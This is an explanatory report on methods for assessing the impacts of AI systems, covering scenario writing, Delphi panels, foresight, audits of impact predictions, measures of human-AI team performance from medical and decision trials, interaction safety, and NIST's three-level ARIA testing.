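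If harm appears later, the dated written answer provides evidence of whether it was foreseeable, so the argument doesn't have to depend on what people say they remember. If the form lists the risk as high, the office cannot easily claim that nobody could have expected the harm. If the form doesn't list the harm, an investigator can ask how the office searched for risks and whether a careful search would have found it.

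A common form should also let an authority compare deployers. If nine towns report unequal error rates for people with foreign documents and a tenth reports none, the tenth may have better software or may not have checked, so an inspector would know to look there first. This only works if the authority has staff who read the forms and understand rights. FRA considers self-assessment effective only alongside independent oversight with adequate resources. It also notes that deployers don't necessarily have to publish their results in full, which keeps journalists, researchers and claimants from doing the checking instead.

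ECNL says the temptation to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist is strong and dangerous. The benefits office could do this by writing "caseworker reviews all flags" under human oversight and "low" under discrimination. But it would have signed those answers and sent them to an authority. If an inspector later asked what test supported "low", the office would have to produce the test or admit that it had never done one.

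## Looking for effects that no one has listed yet

A deployer can enter on the Article 27 form only harms that somebody has already thought of. The benefits office, for example, would have had to imagine the people who never apply. Assessors can deliberately look for overlooked harms, and the table gives the main methods. Each produces a list of possible effects but can't show which will happen.

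| Method | What the assessor needs | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario writing | A plain description of the system, and writers in different positions | Each writer tells a short story about the system's future use. Researchers label the effects in the stories and merge the labels | A list of effects, with passages that show how each could come about |
| Delphi panel | Open questions, and experts who answer anonymously | Organisers condense the answers. In later rounds the experts rank them and comment on them | A ranked list |
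| Workshop with affected groups | A planned use of the system, and people who would have to live with it | Participants go through the use together, raise objections and suggest changes | Effects, disagreements and alternatives |
| Foresight exercise | Trends and early signs of change | Participants build several contrasting futures and test a plan against each | Conditions under which the plan would fail |
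| Model-drafted list | A description of the system, and a language model | The model generates users, situations and harms. People check them, delete some and add their own | Many candidate effects in a short time |

### What story writers find

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked EU residents to imagine how generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, could harm the news. They recruited 52 people for each of three groups: ordinary news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and information technology workers. Each person wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future in their own society. The story had to have characters with goals and a plot that led to some harm. People in a trial run had found it hard to invent characters in roles they didn't know, so the final instructions gave each group a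 main character who belonged to that group.

Two of the researchers separately labelled the harms in 30 stories and compared their labels, and then one of them labelled the rest. They removed 20 stories that were off the subject and 17 that a language model might have written, which left 119 stories.

Their list contains 50 harms. All three groups named nine of them, including job losses, misinformation and polarisation, while 20 others were each named by only one group. The technology workers named 30 of the 50, so a company that asked only its engineers could have missed the rest, including addiction, mental harm and damage to reputations. News consumers wrote the fewest stories (35) but supplied 11 of the 20 harms that only one group named.

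The groups probably differ less than these counts suggest. "Hacking" appears only under the technology workers and "cybersecurity" only under the news consumers, but the two labels cover much the same thing. Only news consumers wrote stories about copyright, but content creators were especially likely to mention it when the researchers then asked how to reduce the harms.

Chance also makes groups look different. If a fraction *p* of people would think of a given harm, the probability that at least one of *n* writers mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one person in fifty would think of the harm, this probability is 51% with 35 writers and 91% with all 119. Exactly one of the study's three groups (35, 41 and 43 writers) would name such a harm about a third of the time, even if every writer were equally likely to think of it.

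Adding more writers therefore helps, but slowly, and finding someone who knows the setting first-hand often takes less effort. At the pneumonia hospital, one admissions nurse would probably have been more useful than a hundred randomly chosen members of the public.

None of the 119 stories mentioned the environmental harm of generative AI, which experts regularly list. The instructions focused on the news, and none of the writers connected that topic to the environment. Kieslich and colleagues took this as a reason to use stories alongside expert lists. It also shows how much the results depend on the wording of the task.

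The news study covered only harms. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) let 106 people in the United States choose whether to write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots. Benefits to individuals appeared in 47 stories and harms to individuals in 40, but benefits to society appeared in only five and harms to society in 26. If the participants are right, a company that surveys its customers about their own experience will get much more positive answers than one that asks them about effects on society.

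Some effects came up only once. One writer expected birth rates to fall because heavy chatbot users would become isolated, and another expected people to abandon religion. The number of mentions does not show how likely an effect is. White writers described harms more often than others did (59% of their stories against 44%), though Kieslich and colleagues warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions about such differences.

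Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) defended the method in a short paper, *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*. They argued that the AI Act leaves the search for "reasonably foreseeable" risks largely to technology providers, who may concentrate on the risks that disrupt their business least. They admitted that story writing can be costly and produces no standard metrics. The news study paid its writers only about £1,750 in total, so most of the cost must be the researchers' time. A benefits office could afford the stories but may have nobody who knows how to label them.

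### Panels, workshops and foresight

Delphi panels suit questions that need specialist knowledge. *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* (Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) used one to study how AI could change the way health authorities communicate in emergencies. The researchers invited 171 experts, and 54 of them, from 27 countries, answered open questions in the first round. The researchers condensed the answers into 20 challenges and risks and seven scenarios for the next five years. In the second round, 34 of the experts picked their top three risks and could dispute the earlier results. The answers were anonymous, which keeps an expert's reputation from swaying the others.

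The experts rated each of the seven scenarios from one to five for likelihood and, separately, for importance. An erosion of public trust ranked fourth for likelihood (3.94) but first for importance (4.74). If the researchers had asked only about likelihood, they would not have learned that the experts considered this scenario the most important.

Almost half of the experts on the panel described their knowledge of AI as basic, and no patients or members of the public took part. For instance, the experts were sceptical about using AI to engage with local communities, but nobody asked those communities whether they agreed.

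A workshop with affected people can fill that gap. Kieslich and colleagues advise organisers who work with marginalised groups to build trust, learn about the group's history, and accept solutions different from those they had in mind. In the Chicago case, residents might have proposed spending the money on something other than heat maps. Participants can build on one another's ideas, which a survey doesn't allow, but a confident speaker can also set the subject for everyone. This is less of a problem if each person writes a story alone before the discussion. Some people will still be unable or unwilling to come, and they may be the ones with the most to lose.

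Foresight exercises look further ahead and at larger units. In October 2026, FRA presented a report on changes that could shape fundamental rights by 2040, together with a guide to including rights in foresight work (*Towards a stronger future for fundamental rights in Europe*, 2026). VTT, a Finnish research organisation involved in the project, says the guide was produced because people who do foresight do not explicitly consider fundamental rights.

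FRA's *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union* explains how the agency built its five scenarios. Its team first collected trends, faint early signs of change, and unlikely events that would have large effects. It then chose two uncertainties, whether the EU will be strong or weak and whether global relations will be collaborative or hostile. At a workshop, 35 experts from EU institutions, human rights bodies, universities and civil society worked out what could drive each future and checked that the scenarios were consistent. FRA later used the scenarios to develop policy options, which it then tested against possible disruptions. The guide supplied checkpoints for both the process, such as whether the group was diverse enough, and the content, such as whether the group was discussing the uncertainties that matter most for rights.

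The benefits office could borrow the last step. Its plan depends on the provider correcting the software when the office finds a problem. If the provider were in another country and global relations turned hostile, the corrections might stop, so the office should keep enough trained staff to process claims by hand. But scenarios on this scale are too coarse to show what happens at one benefits counter. In one of FRA's scenarios, ecosystems have become legal persons and people still disagree about whether AI agents should become legal persons too. This may start a useful debate among policymakers, but a deployer can't measure what the scenario describes.

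### Lists drafted by language models

Language models can generate candidate effects quickly, but researchers have often used them more narrowly. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write stories about harms they specified, such as sensationalism in the news, and then rewrite each story as if a certain policy were in force. People rated the results. This makes a known harm vivid and helps people compare policies, but it isn't a search for new harms.

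*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) uses model-written stories because they isolate a single effect, while people tend to combine several. Combining effects makes a story harder to rate, but an assessor often needs to see how they connect. Writers in the news study described publishers under economic pressure who used AI without checking it, which led to errors and then to readers who trusted nothing. A list with separate entries for revenue, accuracy and trust would not show how each problem led to the next.

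A model can also prompt people to think of possible harms instead of listing the harms for them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, started from 38 health products and ideas, such as an app that estimates heart rate with a phone camera. For each one, a model specified who would use it, on whom, in what setting, and how it might help or fail. The model then role-played everyone involved and condensed the result into a five-sentence story. People who read such stories before listing possible harms spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types. Among those who read no stories, 79.1% of the answers concerned privacy or well-being.

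This large difference in breadth doesn't show that the additional harms were real or important. The model had built a potential harm into every story, so some readers may have repeated what they had read. Zhao and colleagues also worry that people who get their list of harms from a machine will rely on its judgement and stop thinking about the problem. An assessor can guard against this by asking people what harms they foresee before showing them the model's list.

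Researchers are starting to automate the ratings too. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) adjusted a language model to make its scores for severity, magnitude and plausibility correlate with lay people's. One of its two datasets had 234 rated stories, and the human ratings varied so much that the model was hard to fit. Even a perfectly fitted model would only predict what people think of a harm, so its scores would leave out anything the raters had ignored.

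### An AI tutor at school

In this invented example, a secondary school with 600 pupils wants to introduce an AI tutor for maths homework. The deputy head asks 24 people (eight pupils, six parents, six teachers and four other staff) to each write a story set two years after the tutor arrives. They can describe good or bad effects.

The first story comes from the librarian, who runs a homework club after school. Sara, who is 13, shares a bedroom with two brothers and has always done her homework at the club. Her friends stop coming because they now have the tutor at home. By spring only six pupils are left, so the school closes the club to save money. Sara now does her exercises on a phone in the kitchen and accepts every hint, because she wants to finish before dinner. Because her homework is perfect, her teacher doesn't notice that she hasn't learned fractions.

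The deputy head finds four effects in this story. The club closes, which hurts pupils who depend on it whether or not they use the tutor. Pupils take hints instead of working things out. Teachers can no longer tell from homework who is struggling. The tutor helps children less if they have no quiet place to use it. She labels the other stories in the same way, and a colleague independently labels some of them as a check. She asks a language model for further harms only after this is done. One of the results is that the tutor may explain things badly to pupils who are still learning the language of the school. After merging duplicates, she has 31 effects.

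She can't measure all 31 effects, so she keeps those that would matter a good deal to the pupils they reached, that the school could observe within a year, and that could change what the school does. She ignores how many people mentioned each effect, because only the librarian thought of the club. She leaves out a nationwide fall in the number of maths teachers, which would be serious but which one school couldn't detect. Six effects remain, and she files the other 25 with her reason for leaving out each one. Half of the classes will get the tutor a year later than the rest, so she can compare the two groups.

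| Possible effect | Who raised it | Indicator | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils get worse at solving problems alone | Teachers, parents | A short test each term without the tutor | Classes with the tutor do at least as well as the waiting classes |
| Teachers stop noticing who is struggling | Librarian | Teachers name the pupils they think will fail a class quiz, before the quiz | Teachers name as large a share of the failing pupils as before |
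| The homework club empties, and its regulars lose a place to work | Librarian | Weekly attendance; homework that the regulars hand in | Attendance holds, or the regulars hand in as much as before |
| Pupils take personal troubles to the tutor instead of an adult | Pupils | An anonymous question about whom they would turn to | The share who name an adult doesn't fall |
| The tutor explains badly to pupils who are learning the language | Language model | Exercises solved after a hint, compared among pupils with equal maths scores | Both groups solve about as many |
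| Pupils who never ask questions in class finally get help | Parents | Progress of pupils whom teachers listed as quiet before the launch | They progress no faster than quiet pupils in the waiting classes |

The last column takes the most thought, because "teachers notice as many as before" means little without a number. Suppose 20 pupils fail a quiz just before the launch, and their teachers had named 14 of them in advance. The deputy head could write down that if teachers name 13 or more out of 20 after two terms, the result counts against the prediction, and if they name eight or fewer, it supports it. With so few pupils, anything in between could easily be chance. She has to run the first quiz before the tutor arrives, because afterwards nobody can find out how many struggling pupils the teachers used to notice.

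She can get some evidence about the fourth effect before buying anything. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) turns concepts from experts and existing benchmarks into 809 metrics of how a model treats its users, with matched situations for teenagers and adults. In 48,540 simulated conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. If the model behind the tutor did badly with teenagers, the school would have good reason to question the supplier. But she can't use the test to find out whether her own pupils will stop talking to adults, because no real pupils took part.

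### Do the predictions come true?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing a set of AI impact predictions with what happened later. Someone could soon try this with the stories about the news, which are set in 2028. Kieslich and colleagues would object that their scenarios show what is plausible and don't predict anything. That is fair for a story, but a deployer who rates a risk as "low" on an official form has made a prediction.

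The longest record comes from environmental impact assessment, in which developers of mines, roads and similar projects forecast damage before building. R. C. Buckley published the first national audit of such forecasts, covering Australia, in 1991. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. Average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points, even though Buckley excluded the many vague statements and counted only testable, numerical predictions. Accuracy here means how close the predicted size of an effect came to its actual size, not the share of predictions that came true.

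A British audit looks more encouraging. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to check 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could audit 488 of them, and judged 383 of these (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. "Nearly accurate" is a more forgiving standard than Buckley's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The other 377 predictions could not be audited, so fewer than half of the 865 were confirmed.

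Both audits started from the effects that the assessors had listed, so they can show how often those effects turned out as described, but not how many unlisted effects occurred. To find the unlisted effects, an auditor would have to collect everything that changed around a finished project and then look for each change in the original statement.

Even the simpler kind of audit is rare. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand, counts only a handful of studies that have tried to verify predictions. Joanne Treweek, an ecologist quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, blames a lack of monitoring for holding back prediction methods, since assessors who never learn how their forecasts turned out can't improve them. AI assessors will probably do worse than environmental ones, at least at first, because trust is harder to measure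 than noise or dust, and AI systems, unlike roads, can be changed by software updates months after release.

### Two ways to miss an effect

When an effect surprises everyone, it is worth checking whether someone had already listed it. The story writers never thought of AI's environmental harm. The health experts did list dependence on a provider as a risk, but only one of the 34 ranked it in the top three. If a supplier withdraws its software during an epidemic, health authorities may call the failure unforeseen, although the experts listed that risk in 2024.

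To find an effect they failed to imagine, assessors need different people, a different question, or evidence from places where the system is already running. Ranking the existing list more carefully won't reveal it. If an effect was listed but given no weight, the problem is the ranking, and another round of stories won't fix it. Limiting each expert to three choices forces useful priorities, but it also puts a risk at the bottom if everyone considers it the fourth most important. Several experts in the same study warned that AI might fail in a crisis if authorities had become too dependent on it, and their warnings could have supported a higher ranking.

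A remedy that takes little effort is to give an indicator to some low-ranked effects that would be severe and are easy to observe. The health authority could check once a year how long it would take to replace its supplier. It should also record why the experts ranked the risk low. If they did so because several suppliers were available, the authority would know to review the ranking when two of them merged.

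### Are long lists just speculation?

Critics of these methods have a good case, because people can add an effect to a list without having to defend it. Writers also draw on what they have heard. Kieslich and colleagues found it unsurprising that all their groups brought up disinformation and job losses, since both were common topics in public debate. Under a safety-first rule, a long list of imagined harms could also keep out a useful system, and the quiet pupils who might have benefited from the tutor would not know what they had missed. A company may conclude that it is safer to list very little, because every effect it writes down becomes evidence that the effect was foreseeable.

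The usual reply is that a list doesn't have to be right to be useful, because it helps people decide what to measure. Even if the librarian's story is completely wrong about the club, it gives the school a reason to count the pupils in the library from September, which takes a minute a week. Without the story, the school would notice a problem only once the room was empty, and nobody would know when numbers had started to fall or where the pupils had gone.

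The reply works for the six effects in the school's table but not for the 25 in the file, which remain speculation until someone finds a way to observe them. Those 25 shouldn't stop the school from trying the tutor, and the deputy head shouldn't cite the length of her list as proof that she was thorough. The British developers also made many predictions, and 377 of them were useless for learning from the result. When a deployer presents fifty possible harms, a reviewer can ask how many have both a measurement from before the launch and a result that would make the deployer drop them from the list.

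## Measuring how people and AI perform together

To find out how an AI system affects its users, an assessor has to test it with users. Developers usually have a score for the system alone, but a British trial of medical chatbots found that such scores can be a very poor guide to what people will achieve with the system.

### Medical advice with and without a user

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom one or two medical scenarios each, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control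 group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
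| People without a model | More often (1.76 times the odds) | About as often as people with a model |

The models alone could name a relevant condition nearly every time, yet people who consulted them did worse at this than people who didn't.

The transcripts help to explain why. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, well below their result with the full scenario, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Many users then left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with only 38.7% of the conditions in users' final lists. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described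 the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without people would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from a benchmark of medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on a scenario had no relation to how real people did on it.

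Simulated users may do better than real people would because they are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users provided more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. They are still useful for comparing many versions of a product quickly, but a developer has to check the final version with people.

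All three models in the medical trial are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models and real users. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) came close when they tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, but no patients took part. They were responding to a study that found ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In that study, the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore compared exam-style questions with messages like those a patient might write.

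*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a complete test case and what a patient types. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A newer chatbot that asks good questions might also close much of the gap, so the percentages from the British trial are a poor guide to how well people would do today.

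Evidence from another field suggests that newer models help users more, but that a gap remains between models working alone and people using them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat a control group on seven of eight biology benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

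### Three conditions and two differences

A good test needs three scores on the same cases: one for people alone, one for the AI alone and one for the two together. Researchers can compute two differences from them:

- augmentation = score together − score of the person alone
- synergy = score together − the higher of the two separate scores

Suppose a caseworker judges 70% of files correctly, the AI judges 85% correctly, and the caseworker using the AI judges 80% correctly. Augmentation is 80 − 70 = +10 points, and synergy is 80 − 85 = −5 points. The AI has helped the caseworker, but the office would have made fewer mistakes by adopting the AI's answers.

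*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a real experiment that had both kinds of result. The experiment used the same interface for different tasks, and the AI was equally accurate in the two tasks shown here.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented files | 70% | 85% | 80% | +10 | −5 |
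| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Some researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell its good advice from its bad.

The right measure depends on the decision. If the law requires a person to decide, augmentation shows whether that person should have the AI. Synergy shows whether the pair is more accurate than either would be alone. Negative synergy isn't enough reason to remove the person, because a caseworker can also listen to an applicant's objection and answer for the decision, and an accuracy score measures neither. But if synergy is negative because the AI does better alone, an office can't justify human review as a way to make decisions more accurate.

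The control group should be free to use whatever people would normally use if they didn't have the AI. If the British researchers had forbidden their control group to search the internet, the chatbots would have seemed more useful than they were.

Small tests also tend to underestimate synergy, because they compare the pair's score with the higher of two uncertain scores, the person's and the AI's. Suppose the person and the AI would each get 75% in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of three points. The higher of the two will average about 76.7%, so a pair that also gets 75% will seem to lose 1.7 points. Researchers need about 900 cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 85% to 80% at the usual level of significance, and more if a few people judge many cases each.

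### What the pooled experiments found

In most experiments, human–AI teams have not done as well as the winning teams in freestyle chess, where people could play with computers. Supporters of human–AI teamwork often cite this example. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) recount in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* that the winning teams had the best ways of working with computers, though not the best players or the best computers.

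Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Augmentation was 0.64, a medium to large gain, but synergy was −0.23, a small loss.

The loss occurred mainly in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, synergy was positive (0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, because only 34 results came from such tasks. The relative strength of the partners mattered more than the kind of task. Working together brought a gain of 0.46 over the better partner when people were better than the AI, and a loss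 of 0.54 when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
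| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |
| Dividing the work | No significant effect, but only three experiments | More augmentation and more synergy |
| AI explains its advice | No significant effect | More augmentation |

The synergy figure is lower than before, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the drop doesn't show that teamwork has got worse. The experiments do now support different advice. In 2024 the researchers suggested that people should study explanations less, but explanations are now associated with larger gains. Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task also looks more promising than before. However, the experiments differ in many ways at once, so these associations don't prove that explanations or division of labour caused the gains.

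Only 9% of the results in the new analysis compare the human-AI pair with the AI alone, so most researchers still don't measure what they need to calculate synergy. The results also vary so much that readers can learn little about any particular product from an average. The automated reading is another source of error, because the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different model family checked more papers, and its results mostly matched the first AI's, but two models can misread a paper in the same way.

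Two medical trials published in 2026 had different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those who had it put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* found no gain in speed or accuracy when teams of students used a model in simulated emergencies. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. The teams often paused to read its output, which seems to have replaced some of their usual discussion, so the setting may explain part of the difference in results.

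The remaining trial measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 52 clinicians had help from a language model and 51 did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the AI, but the result was also compatible with no effect. The researchers found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone. Failure was already rare, so even much better advice could have prevented only a few cases. A deployer who wants to claim that patients benefit has to measure patient outcomes, since a better diagnosis on paper may change little for them.

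### Counting right and wrong advice

Two offices can have the same joint score but respond to the AI's advice very differently. To measure the difference, an assessor counts how often people accept or reject the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In this invented example, two offices each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 850 of them.

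| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 748 | 800 |
| Right advice rejected | 102 | 50 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 98 | 150 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 52 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |

Both offices score 80%, as in the earlier example, but staff in Office B catch none of the errors, so their review adds nothing.

The counts also show why the synergy is negative. In a yes-or-no task, people gain one case over the AI each time they reject wrong advice and lose one each time they reject right advice. In Office A, they rejected 52 wrong answers and 102 right ones, so their score differed from the AI's by 52 − 102 = −50 cases, or −5 points. The calculation is less simple in tasks with more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects wrong advice may choose another wrong answer.

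The housing benefits office could do this count before launching the software by giving caseworkers a sample of last year's applications with the software's flags, including some wrong ones, and the usual time to decide. It should also find out what caseworkers would have decided without the software, because those who agree with a flag might have reached the same decision anyway. Caseworkers could write down a decision before seeing the flag, but they may then be less willing to change it. Using a separate group that never sees the flags avoids this problem but requires more staff.

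Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, did such a count with 38 doctors. They built a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of two treatments before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

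| Recommendation | Not stopped | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (152) | 108 | 44 | 29% |
| Unsafe (76) | 13 | 63 | 83% |

According to the paper's abstract, doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. A hospital can count on it only if a senior doctor is available, so 83% is the better figure for a night shift without one.

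In ordinary use, doctors may stop fewer than 83% of unsafe recommendations. The researchers invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, which they acknowledged could have made doctors stop them more often. A third of the advice was also unsafe, which would be a terrible rate for a real product. If only 100 of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would let 17 unsafe recommendations through and stop about 2,870 safe ones, so 97% of their objections would concern safe advice. Doctors might well stop objecting after a few weeks of this. Stopping safe advice isn't always a mistake, though, because nobody knows the best dose for each sepsis patient and the doctor may have chosen another reasonable one.

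Festor and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved the doctors' own doses:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 150 ml, the influence score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of zero means the doctor ignored the advice, and one means the doctor adopted it completely. The study found no significant difference in this score between safe and unsafe advice. This is worrying because the same score means a bigger change in dose when the recommendation is extreme than when it is moderate. Asking doctors only whether they would stop the machine would not have revealed this.

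In an eye-tracking study, 19 doctors looked at unsafe AI recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart. A provider who lists explanations as a safety measure should therefore have evidence that users read them when the advice is wrong.

### Who can do which part of the task

To learn how to fix errors, which counting them doesn't show, an assessor can use *interdependence analysis*. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues described it in *Coactive Design* (2014), a paper on teams of people and robots. The designer splits a task into subtasks and asks who can do each one, how reliably, and who could assist. The answers determine what each partner must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how one can direct the other.

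In Borsci and colleagues' example of the robot and the hose, the operator needs to know where the robot is about to go, early enough to redirect it. The same analysis applies to a medical chatbot.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can assist | What each needs to see or predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the symptoms | The user | The chatbot, by asking about what is missing | The chatbot needs the symptoms that the user thinks are unimportant; the user needs to see why a question matters |
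| List possible conditions | The chatbot | The user, by correcting misunderstandings | The user needs to see which symptoms the list relies on |
| Choose the most likely condition | The chatbot, less reliably; most users only with help | The user, by checking for a further sign | The user needs to see how the conditions differ and which are urgent |
| Get help in time | The user | The chatbot, by naming a place and a deadline | The chatbot needs to know what could prevent the user from going |

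The British trial found failures in the first and third rows. Users described their symptoms incompletely, and they did little better than chance at picking the right conditions from those the chatbots had mentioned. Giving the models more medical knowledge would mainly improve results in the second row, where they were already strong. A developer could instead make the chatbot ask three questions before giving advice, then repeat the trial to see whether more users name the right condition.

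The method has no scores, and it relies on designers who know the task well. For example, designers who have never watched a frightened person describe a symptom may wrongly write "reliable" in the first row. The table works best as a list of guesses about where the pair will fail, to be checked by watching people use the system.

### Conversations that go wrong later

Most tests score one answer at a time. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that this misses harm that develops over several steps, as the AI's output changes what a person does and the person's response changes what the AI does next. Engineers have long dealt with such feedback loops in aircraft and cars. For example, a car that accelerates towards stopped traffic hasn't hit anything yet, but it may soon be unable to stop in time.

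In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help heating food, and the chatbot recommends putting it in a bowl. The advice is harmless in itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe answer would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

In a simplified form of their model, the world is in some state *s* at each step *t*. The AI takes an action *a*, the person takes an action *h*, and together these produce the next state:

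*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

The person's beliefs and the AI's record of the conversation also change at each step. Bajcsy and Fisac call an interaction safe only if it meets the person's critical needs at every step. This is stricter than requiring a high average score, because one fire makes the interaction unsafe no matter how many useful recipes the AI gives. They propose a "safety filter" that would check each planned output against the ways a person might respond and change it only as much as needed to prevent harm.

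Assessors therefore need to test whole interactions, up to the point where the person acts. A small risk per answer can add up. If each exchange had a 1% chance of leading to harm, independently of the others, a conversation of 50 exchanges would have a 39% chance. In a real conversation the exchanges aren't independent, since a misunderstanding in the second message can affect all the later ones, so assessors can't work out the risk from single answers.

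Bajcsy and Fisac propose a research plan whose hardest problem is predicting people. They want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, but recognise that too much pessimism makes a system overcautious. A chatbot that accounted for every conceivable misuse of a bowl, for example, could hardly recommend cooking. They hope language models can simulate people realistically, but studies of simulated users are discouraging because these users tend to explain everything and cooperate, which makes them poorly suited to safety tests.

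### Three levels of testing at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried out a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests each application at three levels. According to NIST's design document, *model testing* confirms claimed capabilities, testers try to cause failures in *red teaming*, and *field testing* examines the good and bad effects of regular use. Only field testing can show which content people come across and, as NIST notes, how often and for whom it does good or harm.

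Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan trips. These tasks stand in for more serious ones. A plot twist, for example, represents private or dangerous information that an application should withhold. Experts annotated 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

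NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from zero to ten, and a higher score means more risk that the output won't meet the requirements of its intended use.

| Level | What testers do | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Send a fixed set of questions | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | Try to make the application break its rules | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
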